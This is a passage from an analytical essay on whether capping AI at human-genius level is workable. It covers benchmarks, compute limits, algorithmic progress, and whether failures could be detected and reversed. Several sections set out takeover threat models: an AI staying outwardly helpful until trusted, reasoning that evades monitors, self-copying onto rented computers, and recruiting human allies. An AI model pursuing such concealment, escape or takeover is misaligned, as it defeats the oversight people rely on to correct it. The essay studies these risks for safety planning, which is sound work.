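One number could therefore support a different limit, in which developers agree not to build anything more capable than a particular existing model whose dangerous abilities they have already measured. If all models had the same relative strengths and weaknesses, a model with a lower general score would also be weaker at every ability, including the dangerous ones. The agreement would then limit those abilities without anyone having to define human level. This is the best use of the general-factor evidence for supporters of a cap, but it works only while new models keep the same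 pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

There are some signs that the general factor is weakening. Krakauer divided the models by release date and found that one factor explained 92% of the variation on four tests among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group included the first models trained to reason at length before answering, but it contained only four models, which Krakauer admits is too few to confirm a second factor. A group of uniformly strong models will also tend to produce a weaker general factor, just as height explains less about success at basketball among professionals than among the whole population.

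Krakauer reports a further sign of specialisation: after he removed the general factor, most pairs of tests were negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the factor can by itself produce an average of about −0.25. When five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that does better on one test than its general level predicts must do worse on others. Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic problems with programming. These correlations are more informative, and suggest that models can have different strengths at the same general level.

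Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second factor that is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at acting independently on long tasks but relatively bad at vision and mathematics. Two models with the same overall score could therefore differ in how well they act without supervision, which matters a great deal for safety.

Ordinary exceptions are common too. A correlation of 0.68 between two tests means that rankings on one account for less than half of the variation in rankings on the other (0.68² is about 46%). Specialised models can depart even further from the pattern. *Frontier Lag* quotes Epoch AI's own warning that narrow models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain." A model built only to design viruses could therefore score well below a ceiling on general ability.

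Developers can also deliberately make a model stronger or weaker in particular areas. Anthropic may have done this by leaving some cyberattack training out of Opus 5. Extra cyberattack training could greatly increase that dangerous ability while barely changing the model's overall score.

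## Whether a ceiling can be set in advance and held

Even with a good measure of an AI's ability, a developer would still have to stop its progress at the right level. That is much easier if AI systems take a long time to get from the level of an ordinary person to that of a genius. Developers could track progress over decades and stop it short of the ceiling, but if it took only a day, they would probably notice only after the AI had passed the ceiling.

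### From an ordinary person to Einstein

Yudkowsky thinks the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he draws a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee and these two humans all near the left-hand end, and leaves the rest of the line for much greater minds. The two humans are close together because their brains have the same parts, and Einstein's has at most a few "engine tweaks". The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* that, on this view, an AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might reach that of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January.

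Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that the similarity of human brains doesn't imply that AI will progress quickly from the level of less able people to that of the most able. She compares people to rocket cars that share one design, although some can barely crawl. If a car is slow because its fuel tank is broken, it can be fixed in an afternoon. Somebody who has just built a first car that goes two miles an hour may need two centuries to match the repaired car's speed. Less able people may similarly have a good design with faults, such as harmful mutations, whereas AI developers don't have the design yet.

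This removes a reason to think the range is narrow, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. The evidence for that comes mainly from games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), of which Grace is the main author, dates the first beginner-level chess program to 1957 and the first program rated above the best human to 2006. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), from the same project, also found slow crossings. The exception was recognising what is in a photograph, covered in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

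The table compares these with two more recent cases.

| Task | Starting level | Level reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Above the best human | 49 years |
| Go | Beginner | Above the best human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 21 years |
| Recognising images | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |
| Graduate-level science questions | 39%, when experts scored 65% | Above the experts | About 1 year |
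| ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles | 3% | Above the average person | 9 months |

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that, in science, recent systems have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it in one to two years.

Solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle means finding the hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested members of the public, who solved 66% of the puzzles they attempted in the final set. Each puzzle was solved by at least two people. The best models scored 3.0% in May 2025. In February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported a score of 84.6%, verified by the ARC Prize Foundation, and in September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 95.0% for the company's own model. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues still listed these puzzles among the more durable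 human advantages, based on results up to the end of 2025.

The rows don't all cover the same range of ability. The average person on ARC-AGI-2 is far below genius level, and the row for science questions starts with models that already knew a lot. Even so, AI systems crossed the recent ranges much faster than those in board games.

### Why games took so long

Alexander compares several explanations for why AI has been slow to cross the range of human ability. One is Grace's suggestion that harmful mutations widen that range. He accepts that they might, but thinks this doesn't explain why the gap between a mouse and an average person isn't vastly bigger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

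Another possible explanation is that brains are badly suited to chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer to run only the game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is very slow despite the powerful computer. A weak chess player might be doing something similar. But driving uses the seeing and moving that brains are built for, and self-driving cars also seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

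He also considers the explanation that AI is far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so that its average falls in the human range. He thinks this happens, but is surprised that the average would land there so often. If this explanation is right, a slow crossing should give supporters of a cap little reassurance, because an AI whose average is in the human range can still have superhuman abilities.

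Alexander thinks the best-fitting explanation is that people are so far above other animals that the human range of intelligence really is wide, though he finds this hard to believe. On an invented scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A range this wide would give developers more time, but it is also worrying. If evolution produced such a large increase so quickly, intelligence may be easy to scale up once somebody has the basic design, much as adding more hydrogen makes a bigger hydrogen bomb.

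Grace gives a reason general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015), she notes that a chess program gains only 30 to 60 rating points each time its hardware doubles. A very rough calculation from human brain sizes suggests about 300 points per doubling. The human range in chess spans about 2,050 points, so crossing it would take 34 to 68 doublings at the first rate and about 7 at the second. Chollet and colleagues report that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, or about 13 doublings in four years. At that pace, 7 doublings take about two years. Several steps in this calculation are shaky, but the result is close to what Margondai and colleagues found.

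A commenter on Grace's article argues that a chess champion differs from a beginner mostly in years of practice. The history of chess programs may therefore be a poor guide to how long AI would take to cross the range of intelligence that people have before any special training.

Recent evidence suggests that AI takes months to a few years to cross the range of human ability, at least on tasks that researchers can score. At that pace, a developer could normally notice the crossing over several models. But those figures describe the whole field, and a single system can cross much faster. AlphaZero surpassed human knowledge of Go in about a day of training, so a developer would have to test a model repeatedly during training as well as at the end.

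### What a fixed compute limit is worth after two years

Developers could try to avoid this problem by fixing a limit on compute, but better algorithms would weaken the limit, as Aguirre concedes. Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that they become about 3 times as efficient each year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times. The highest published estimates are 16 to 60 times.

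If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after two years a fixed compute budget can do what takes *g*² times as much compute today. The last column shows how much compute would then match a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, the limit Aguirre proposed.

| Yearly gain | Worth of a fixed budget after two years | Compute needed to match today's 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times as much | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
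| 6 times | 36 times as much | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 16 times | 256 times as much | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 3,600 times as much | 2.8 × 10²³ |

In the last two rows, developers could build the equivalent of today's largest permitted model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which Aguirre would require them to report it.

The estimates differ so much partly because researchers measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses test scores and reports faster gains than earlier research did, though it describes the two sets of results as broadly consistent. Test scores probably also reflect some improvements that developers make after pretraining. The highest estimates are uncertain, but if a regulator planned for a threefold gain and the actual gain was sixteenfold, the limit would be useless within two years.

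An average rate can also be misleading, because progress is uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tries to break down an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient in ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. It can account for a gain of about 3,360 times. By far the largest factor, 352, comes from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Better balancing model size and the amount of data adds a factor of 3.7, and other improvements add a factor of 2.6.

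A second discovery as large as the transformer could therefore bring more than five years of expected gains at once, since a 352-fold gain equals about 5.3 years of tripling. The gain also depends on how much compute a developer has, so a test on small models might not show how much an idea will help a large one. The factor of 352 is itself an extrapolation to the compute budgets of 2023.

### Improvements without a larger training run

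A limit on training would also not cover what people do with a model afterwards. Language models became much better at adding large numbers when people asked them to work step by step, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, and this required no further training.

Results on ARC-AGI-1, the earlier version of the visual puzzles, show that ability can follow training compute only loosely. During the 10,000-fold increase in training compute described above, the best scores stayed at around 34%, according to Chollet and colleagues. They rose to 55.5% in the 2024 competition, largely because entrants let their systems search for solutions or adjust themselves while working on each puzzle. Soon afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at $20,000 per puzzle. Someone tracking only training compute would have expected more progress in the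 earlier years and would not have foreseen the later jump.

Developers could limit the compute an AI uses while running, and in some cases this would work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for different amounts of reasoning in the standard set-up. Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at the maximum. (Oddly, it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off.)

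But with the adapter that lets it keep its earlier reasoning, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Its best result cost about $19,000, while its score of 62.7% without the adapter cost $26,000. On the games Astra solved in both set-ups, the adapter also cut token use by about half. A limit on running costs would therefore have favoured the more capable set-up.

A compute limit needs a margin for improvements invented after it is set. It can still be useful, because very large training runs are relatively easy to find and count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more computing hardware over time, or monitor a lot of it from the start.

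### Whether developers would notice the ceiling

If limiting compute can't hold ability steady, developers have to test each model and stop when it gets close to the ceiling. One of the most widely used measures for this is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, METR said that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks, and it could only estimate the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". That is two working days, far less than the months or years of work behind the achievements that earn people the name "genius".

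METR could add longer tasks, but AI systems may soon outgrow those too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that time horizons follow its general capability score quite closely. At the rate of progress it measured, time horizons would grow about 7.6-fold a year, so tasks ten times as long would keep the test useful for only about 14 more months. It projects a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of about 3 to 30 weeks. Testing that directly would require finding skilled people willing to spend months on each task.

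The horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord in which the horizon for 80% success is about four times shorter than for 50%. An employer who needs reliable work should care more about the 80% figure. For a safety limit, even 50% may be too high a threshold, because an AI that can try an attack many times needs to succeed only once.

Other tests have a similarly short useful life. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31.3% on the hardest tier in December 2025. Nine months later, OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra on a corrected version. When a model gets nearly everything right, the test can't measure how much more the model can do.

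A test also gives little warning while models are getting nearly everything wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise. So in May 2025 the puzzles could show that models were below people, but not how far below. Nine months later the models were above the average person. A developer using ARC-AGI-2 to enforce a cap would have had informative scores for less than nine months.

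Tests can exaggerate ability too. Margondai and colleagues describe evidence that models had memorised parts of SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, and cite a finding that 6.5% of the questions in the popular MMLU test contain errors. A developer who overestimates a model stops too early and loses money, while one who underestimates it exceeds the cap.

Reading a model's reasoning might help developers notice that they have underestimated its abilities. In tests where models were explicitly told to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, though Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. This is not evidence that Astra conceals its abilities, but developers would have a harder time catching a later model that did.

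### An AI that can raise its own ceiling

The efficiency gains in the table come from research, and a genius-level AI would be good at research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that when AI matches the best human researchers, developers might start with the equivalent of 100,000 of them. Forbidding each AI to change its own code, as the forum post proposed, would not prevent AI research from producing further gains, because an AI could design a better way to train the next model without changing itself.

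If a capped AI sped up research, it would weaken its own cap, because efficiency gains let a fixed budget achieve more. If efficiency normally improves by a factor of *g* each year, research that is *s* times as fast improves it by *gˢ*. With *g* and *s* both at 3, efficiency improves 27-fold in one year and 729-fold in two, compared with 9-fold in two years without the speed-up.

This kind of research also suits current AI systems well, because researchers can score a new training method by measuring how well a model performs for a given amount of compute. Automated researchers did very well in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which gave them a score, and badly in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, which didn't. A capped AI might therefore be better at making AI more capable than at the alignment research its developers built it to do.

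Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, the whole would take 74% as long, so research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude may also help with the remaining work, which would raise that figure, but people have to spend time checking its output, which would lower it.

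Progress becomes self-sustaining only if the speed of research grows faster than the work each new generation of AI requires. Suppose each generation doubles the speed of research. If the next generation takes 1.5 times as much work to build, it is finished in three-quarters of the time, and progress accelerates. If it takes 2.5 times as much work, it takes 25% longer, and progress slows even though AI is doing the research.

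There is little sign so far that AI has reached the accelerating case. Epoch AI's figures from September 2026 show its capabilities index rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to Astra, the index rose only slightly faster, at about 16 points a year, although Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew enormously during that time. The index could lag, because recent research may not affect a released model for months. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier also suggests acceleration, though faster progress can come from more money and compute as well as from AI doing research.

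Some obstacles are practical. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that human researchers often wait days for an experiment to finish, and an AI that thinks faster has to wait too. It also has to choose which experiments are worth running. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI engineering tasks in which the top AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. That result is from 2025 or earlier, and the humans' advantage on long tasks has probably shrunk since, but Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar weakness in AI agents in 2026.

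A compute limit might slow the loop as well. If an idea's full benefit appears only in large training runs, AI researchers confined to small ones could overlook it. But a rule that limits each training run still permits any number of small experiments, so a developer who wanted this protection would have to limit total compute.

### How far below genius level to stop

All this means that a prudent developer would have to set the limit well below the level they were trying not to exceed. Suppose that training a genius-level model with today's methods would take *F* FLOP. The limit should then be no higher than

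*F* ÷ (*gˢᵗ* × *e*)

Here *t* is the number of years before the developer can lower the limit, and *e* is an allowance for better tools, longer reasoning and other gains after training. With a sixfold yearly gain, research that is 1.35 times as fast, and a tenfold allowance for *e* (a guess), the limit should be about 1/1,260 of *F* if it stays in place for two years. If it is reviewed every year, it could be about 1/110 of *F*. Frequent reviews therefore allow a much higher limit, provided that developers or governments lower it each time.

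Nobody knows the value of *F* in the formula, but a developer could instead choose the margin from tests. Suppose the aim is to stop before an AI can complete projects that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 working hours. If horizons grow 7.6-fold a year, a developer that needed a year to react would have to stop at about 21 hours, which is above the 16 hours at which METR stops trusting its estimates. A developer that needed only six months would have to stop at about 58 hours, which METR can't currently measure.

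So a developer who wanted a year's warning before AI could complete month-long projects would have had to stop at roughly the level of Mythos Preview, and completing such projects takes far less than genius. Better tests of long tasks would allow a higher ceiling. Until they exist, the safest ceiling is a level at which tests can still distinguish one model from the next, even if that leaves an AI much less capable than the one the forum post's author hoped would solve alignment.

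## Whether a failure at genius level could be undone

Even if developers manage to hold an AI at genius level, so that it is no better at anything than the best human, it could still have bad aims. The case for the cap then depends on whether people could notice the failure, stop it and repair the harm.

All three steps have to work, and a plan based on trial and error may need them to work more than once. If people succeeded at each step 90% of the time, for example, they would recover from about 73% of failures (0.9³). If one run of the AI in 20 went seriously wrong, each run would then have about a 1.4% chance of causing irreversible harm, and the chance over ten runs would be about 13%.

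### What recovery requires

People can notice a failure only if the AI leaves evidence they can trace back to it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, worries about this in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Many customers use AI models under agreements that require every conversation to be deleted. If a model used an employee's password to do serious damage, investigators might blame the employee and learn nothing about the model. Keeping records is technically easy, but customers have good reasons to want privacy. Karnofsky suggests compromises, such as storing records securely for a limited time.

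Investigators also have to work out quickly who is responsible, because the right response depends on it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, reports on four runs of an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants had to advise the US president on how to respond, and they favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI.

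An AI with bad aims might also show no sign of them. Karnofsky thinks its best strategy could be to stay helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of almost everything. A cap would make waiting less rewarding, because the AI would not become any cleverer. But people would still give it more work and more access as they came to trust it.

To stop an AI, somebody has to know where every copy is running, have the authority to shut them all down, and be willing to do so. Vox points out that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so shutting down one site would not stop them. Authority is unclear too. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write down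 who must act and when, and then practise the response. Willingness depends partly on whether people can manage without the AI, so a hospital that uses it to run its wards will be slow to switch it off.

Whether a failure can be undone depends on the harm it causes. A company can restore deleted files from a backup and a bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can bring back the dead or make a secret private again after thousands of people have copied it. Repair also requires working institutions and people who still know how to do the jobs they had given to the AI.

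### One genius against a society

No genius working alone has ever overpowered a society. Napoleon was exceptionally able, but he needed armies of hundreds of thousands of men to conquer much of Europe, and he lost when enough other countries combined against him. People become dangerous on that scale by forming groups, gaining resources and persuading others to carry out their plans. An isolated AI with Napoleon's abilities would not have the army he relied on.

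People also hold nearly everything the AI would need. They run the power stations, make and repair the computers, own the land and control the police. To defeat them, an AI would have to secretly take some of these things or persuade people to hand them over. It would be no better at either than a very able criminal, and societies have long experience in dealing with such criminals.

The AI could not easily use its intelligence to get out of this position. It might want to design a more capable successor, but *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that it would have to solve the alignment problem in secret to make sure the successor shared its goals. If alignment is hard for people, it may be hard for a genius-level AI too. That would help keep the threat at genius level, although the same post suggests that an AI in this position might decide to flee.

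It may also be possible to protect the targets. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* describes an optimistic RAND paper on building practical safeguards for American infrastructure, even against a superintelligence. Safeguards that could hold off a superintelligence should be more than enough against an AI no cleverer than their designers.

But the comparison with one human genius has limits. A person who cannot overpower a society may still be able to harm it permanently, for example by releasing a disease. People have also always known how many geniuses they were facing and how fast those geniuses could think, which may not be true of AI.

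### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, RAND researchers examined the most extreme unrecoverable failure, human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The team asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

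It looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but was not impossible. Nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of them. The team could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases or deliberate warming on a huge scale. None of its scenarios could happen by accident, and Vermeer lists four things an AI would need:

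- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The last of these is a serious obstacle for a genius-level AI, since computers need electricity and spare parts. However, the study considered extinction, which is much harder to cause than a failure that can't be undone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, which Vermeer thinks is enough to revive the species, but it would still not be a recoverable failure.

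The Existential Risk Observatory raises a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. People who lost control would probably not get it back, so an AI would not need to hurry. It could keep people alive to run the power stations for as long as it needed them. An AI could therefore cause a permanent loss of control with only an aim that conflicts with human control and the middle two items on Vermeer's list, which are control of important systems and help from people.

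### What copying and speed add

If the quality of an AI's thinking is capped, developers can still copy the AI, run it faster, let it work without rest, and pass what one copy learns to the others.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 copies of an AI each think at 50 times human speed. If they take as much time off as people do, each copy gains 20 years of experience in 146 days, and together they do 50,000 person-years of work in a year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so copies that never stopped would gain the same experience in about 33 days and do about 219,000 person-years of work in a year.

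Copies could also divide up a subject and share what they learned. If they could pool their experience perfectly, 1,000 copies at this speed would gain 137 years of it in a day, even if they worked only human hours. Copies of today's models can share written notes, which are a poor substitute for practice but help them avoid repeating each other's mistakes.

Speed makes supervision much harder. If a laboratory closes at six on Friday evening and reopens at nine on Monday morning, each copy is unsupervised for 63 hours. At 50 times human speed, it could do 3,150 hours of work, or more than a year and a half of a full-time job, before staff read the logs on Monday.

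Copying makes an AI harder to stop because a single surviving copy can start again. Suppose an AI has spread to 1,000 places, and investigators have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. Their chance of finding them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. In practice, finding one copy would often help them find others, and a copy is harmless until it has suitable hardware to run on. Even so, investigators who would almost certainly find any given copy could easily miss at least one of the thousand.

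The danger from many copies also depends on how well they work together. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face the month before.

Some processes would still take as long as they do now. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic accepts that even an AI able to design its own successors could not quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows one. An AI building a factory would have to wait for the concrete to set. People would therefore have longer to respond to a plan that depended on physical work than to one carried out entirely on computers.

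### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. We would worry about them even if none were cleverer than our own best people.

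His estimate of the numbers relies on the fact that training a model takes far more compute than running it. He assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The compute used for training could then run it for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, so whoever trained the AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could also find ways to run more copies on each one.

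These figures come from an older forecast and assume that such an AI arrives around 2036. The result changes enormously with the assumptions. The table also uses the 10²⁷ FLOP limit that Aguirre proposed and the upper estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second that Trazzi and Yampolskiy used for a human brain.

| Compute for training (FLOP) | Compute to run one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies that could run for a year |
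|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁷ | 317,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 317,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁷ | 317 |

In the last row, there would be about as many AIs as employees at a small company, and people would have a good chance of beating them. In the first row, the AIs would outnumber the people in most countries. So a limit on compute could help people recover from a failure even if it limited intelligence poorly.

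Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but he expects a large population of AIs to get around this. They might recruit human allies to rent computers for them, or make it look as if they were doing their assigned work. He also expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, comparing the situation to a revolution, in which people can quickly go from obeying the government to fighting it once they see that others will join them.

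Another reply is that different companies and governments would have their own AIs, which would keep each other in check. Karnofsky thinks this fails if the AIs cooperate against people. But much of his conclusion depends on his starting assumption that the AIs all want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate. That assumption is more plausible for copies of one model, which could share a bad aim, than for models from rival companies. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggests that coordination might be one of the AIs' main obstacles, and that several responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones.

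He argues that restricting the number of copies is not enough by itself. Suppose people ran only a few human-level AIs and used most of the world's computers for other things. He describes this situation, in a phrase borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." One AI that escaped could break into some of those computers or rent them through a human ally, copy itself, earn money and rent more.

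### Amodei's country and Ruthenis's lone genius

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a similar population as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million people appeared somewhere around 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten mental steps for each of ours. He thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Its inhabitants would have no bodies, but they could control existing robots and vehicles, and people already do a lot for others they have never met.

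Amodei's geniuses are above the cap, because he defines them as more skilled than the most capable humans, but a cap would leave much of their advantage intact. Fifty million minds working at ten times human speed would do 500 million person-years of work in a year, even if none was cleverer than an ordinary scientist. That is about a tenth of what the world's five billion working-age people could do in that time. Amodei does not think AI is bound to turn against people, and he considers our odds good if we act carefully. But he is describing what such an AI could do, and a recovery plan has to cover that possibility.

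Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, thinks that even an AGI at the level of a human genius could cause human extinction. Ruthenis would want to experiment only on an AGI at or below the level of an average person.

Ruthenis also expects people to have trouble recognising an AGI while it is still weak. They could test whether an AI can repeat recent scientific discoveries, but it might manage the smaller ones just by combining ideas from distant fields, since it has read far more than any scientist. Major discoveries would be better evidence of general intelligence, but most people could not make those, so an AI that did would already be a genius and, in Ruthenis's view, dangerous.

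One reader doubted that even slightly superhuman AI could clearly defeat everyone, because its developers might not have enough compute to run a billion years' worth of it. The reader suggested increasing an AI's resources very slowly while strengthening the world's defences. The reader's doubt seems right about a single AI running at human speed, which would be much like Napoleon without an army. Ruthenis's claim is much more plausible if the AI can copy itself, so the disagreement is largely about how much hardware it could get.

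### Stopping an AI that has already spread

Once an AI has spread around the world, people may have no good way to stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three drastic responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice: setting off nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue one.

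Vermeer finds none of them reliable. The explosions might not damage well-shielded data centres, and other countries could mistake them for the start of a nuclear war. The internet has so many alternative routes that a shutdown would probably be incomplete, yet it would still disrupt essential services. The hunting AI is speculative and might itself escape control. He concludes that governments need to coordinate and plan before a crisis, and above all to prevent one.

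These findings apply only to an AI that has spread, or soon will. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would be the natural response to a genius-level AI still running where its developers put it. The RAND exercise began with agents already spread across many systems, and many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Both studies therefore give more reason to expect recovery while an AI is still in a known place than after it has spread. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem.

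### Limits on copies, speed and running time

A genius-level cap therefore needs a second limit, on how much an AI can do before people stop it. If *n* copies run at *s* times human speed, and people take *d* days to notice a failure and stop it, the AI has time for

*n* × *s* × *d* ÷ 365 person-years of work

The table uses invented figures and assumes human working hours.

| Copies | Speed | Days to stop it | Work done by then |
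|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 week |
| 1 | 50 | 7 | about 1 year |
| 1,000 | 1 | 7 | 19 years |
| 1,000 | 50 | 7 | 959 years |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 137 years |

A developer who needed a week to respond and wanted to allow at most one person-year of work would have to keep *n* × *s* at or below about 52. If the developer could respond within a day, the limit would rise to 365. A limit of 52 would permit 52 copies at human speed or one copy at 52 times human speed, so limiting copies is of little use without also limiting speed. Person-years are only a rough measure of danger, because 1,000 people working for a day can't always do what one person can do in three years.

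The original proposal's time limit would also have to be set in computation rather than calendar years, since an AI running at 50 times human speed would do three years of thinking in about 22 days.

All three limits depend on the AI running only on computers that its developers control. If someone stole the model, or it copied itself elsewhere, nobody could enforce the limits. Developers could build the AI into special chips that run nothing else, but an AI that understood its own design might be able to write an ordinary software version of itself, so developers would still need strong security around the model. Because of Karnofsky's "dry tinder", governments or cloud companies would also have to watch for anyone secretly running many AIs on rented computers.

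These limits would make the AI much less useful. Karnofsky hopes that even a few months of human-level AI could provide "millions of person-years" of work, some of it on alignment. Doing a million person-years of work in six months would take 40,000 copies running at 50 times human speed. A developer who kept *n* × *s* at 52 would get 26 person-years in the same time, as much as 52 human researchers could do without AI. If the developer could stop a failure within a day, this would rise to about 180 person-years.
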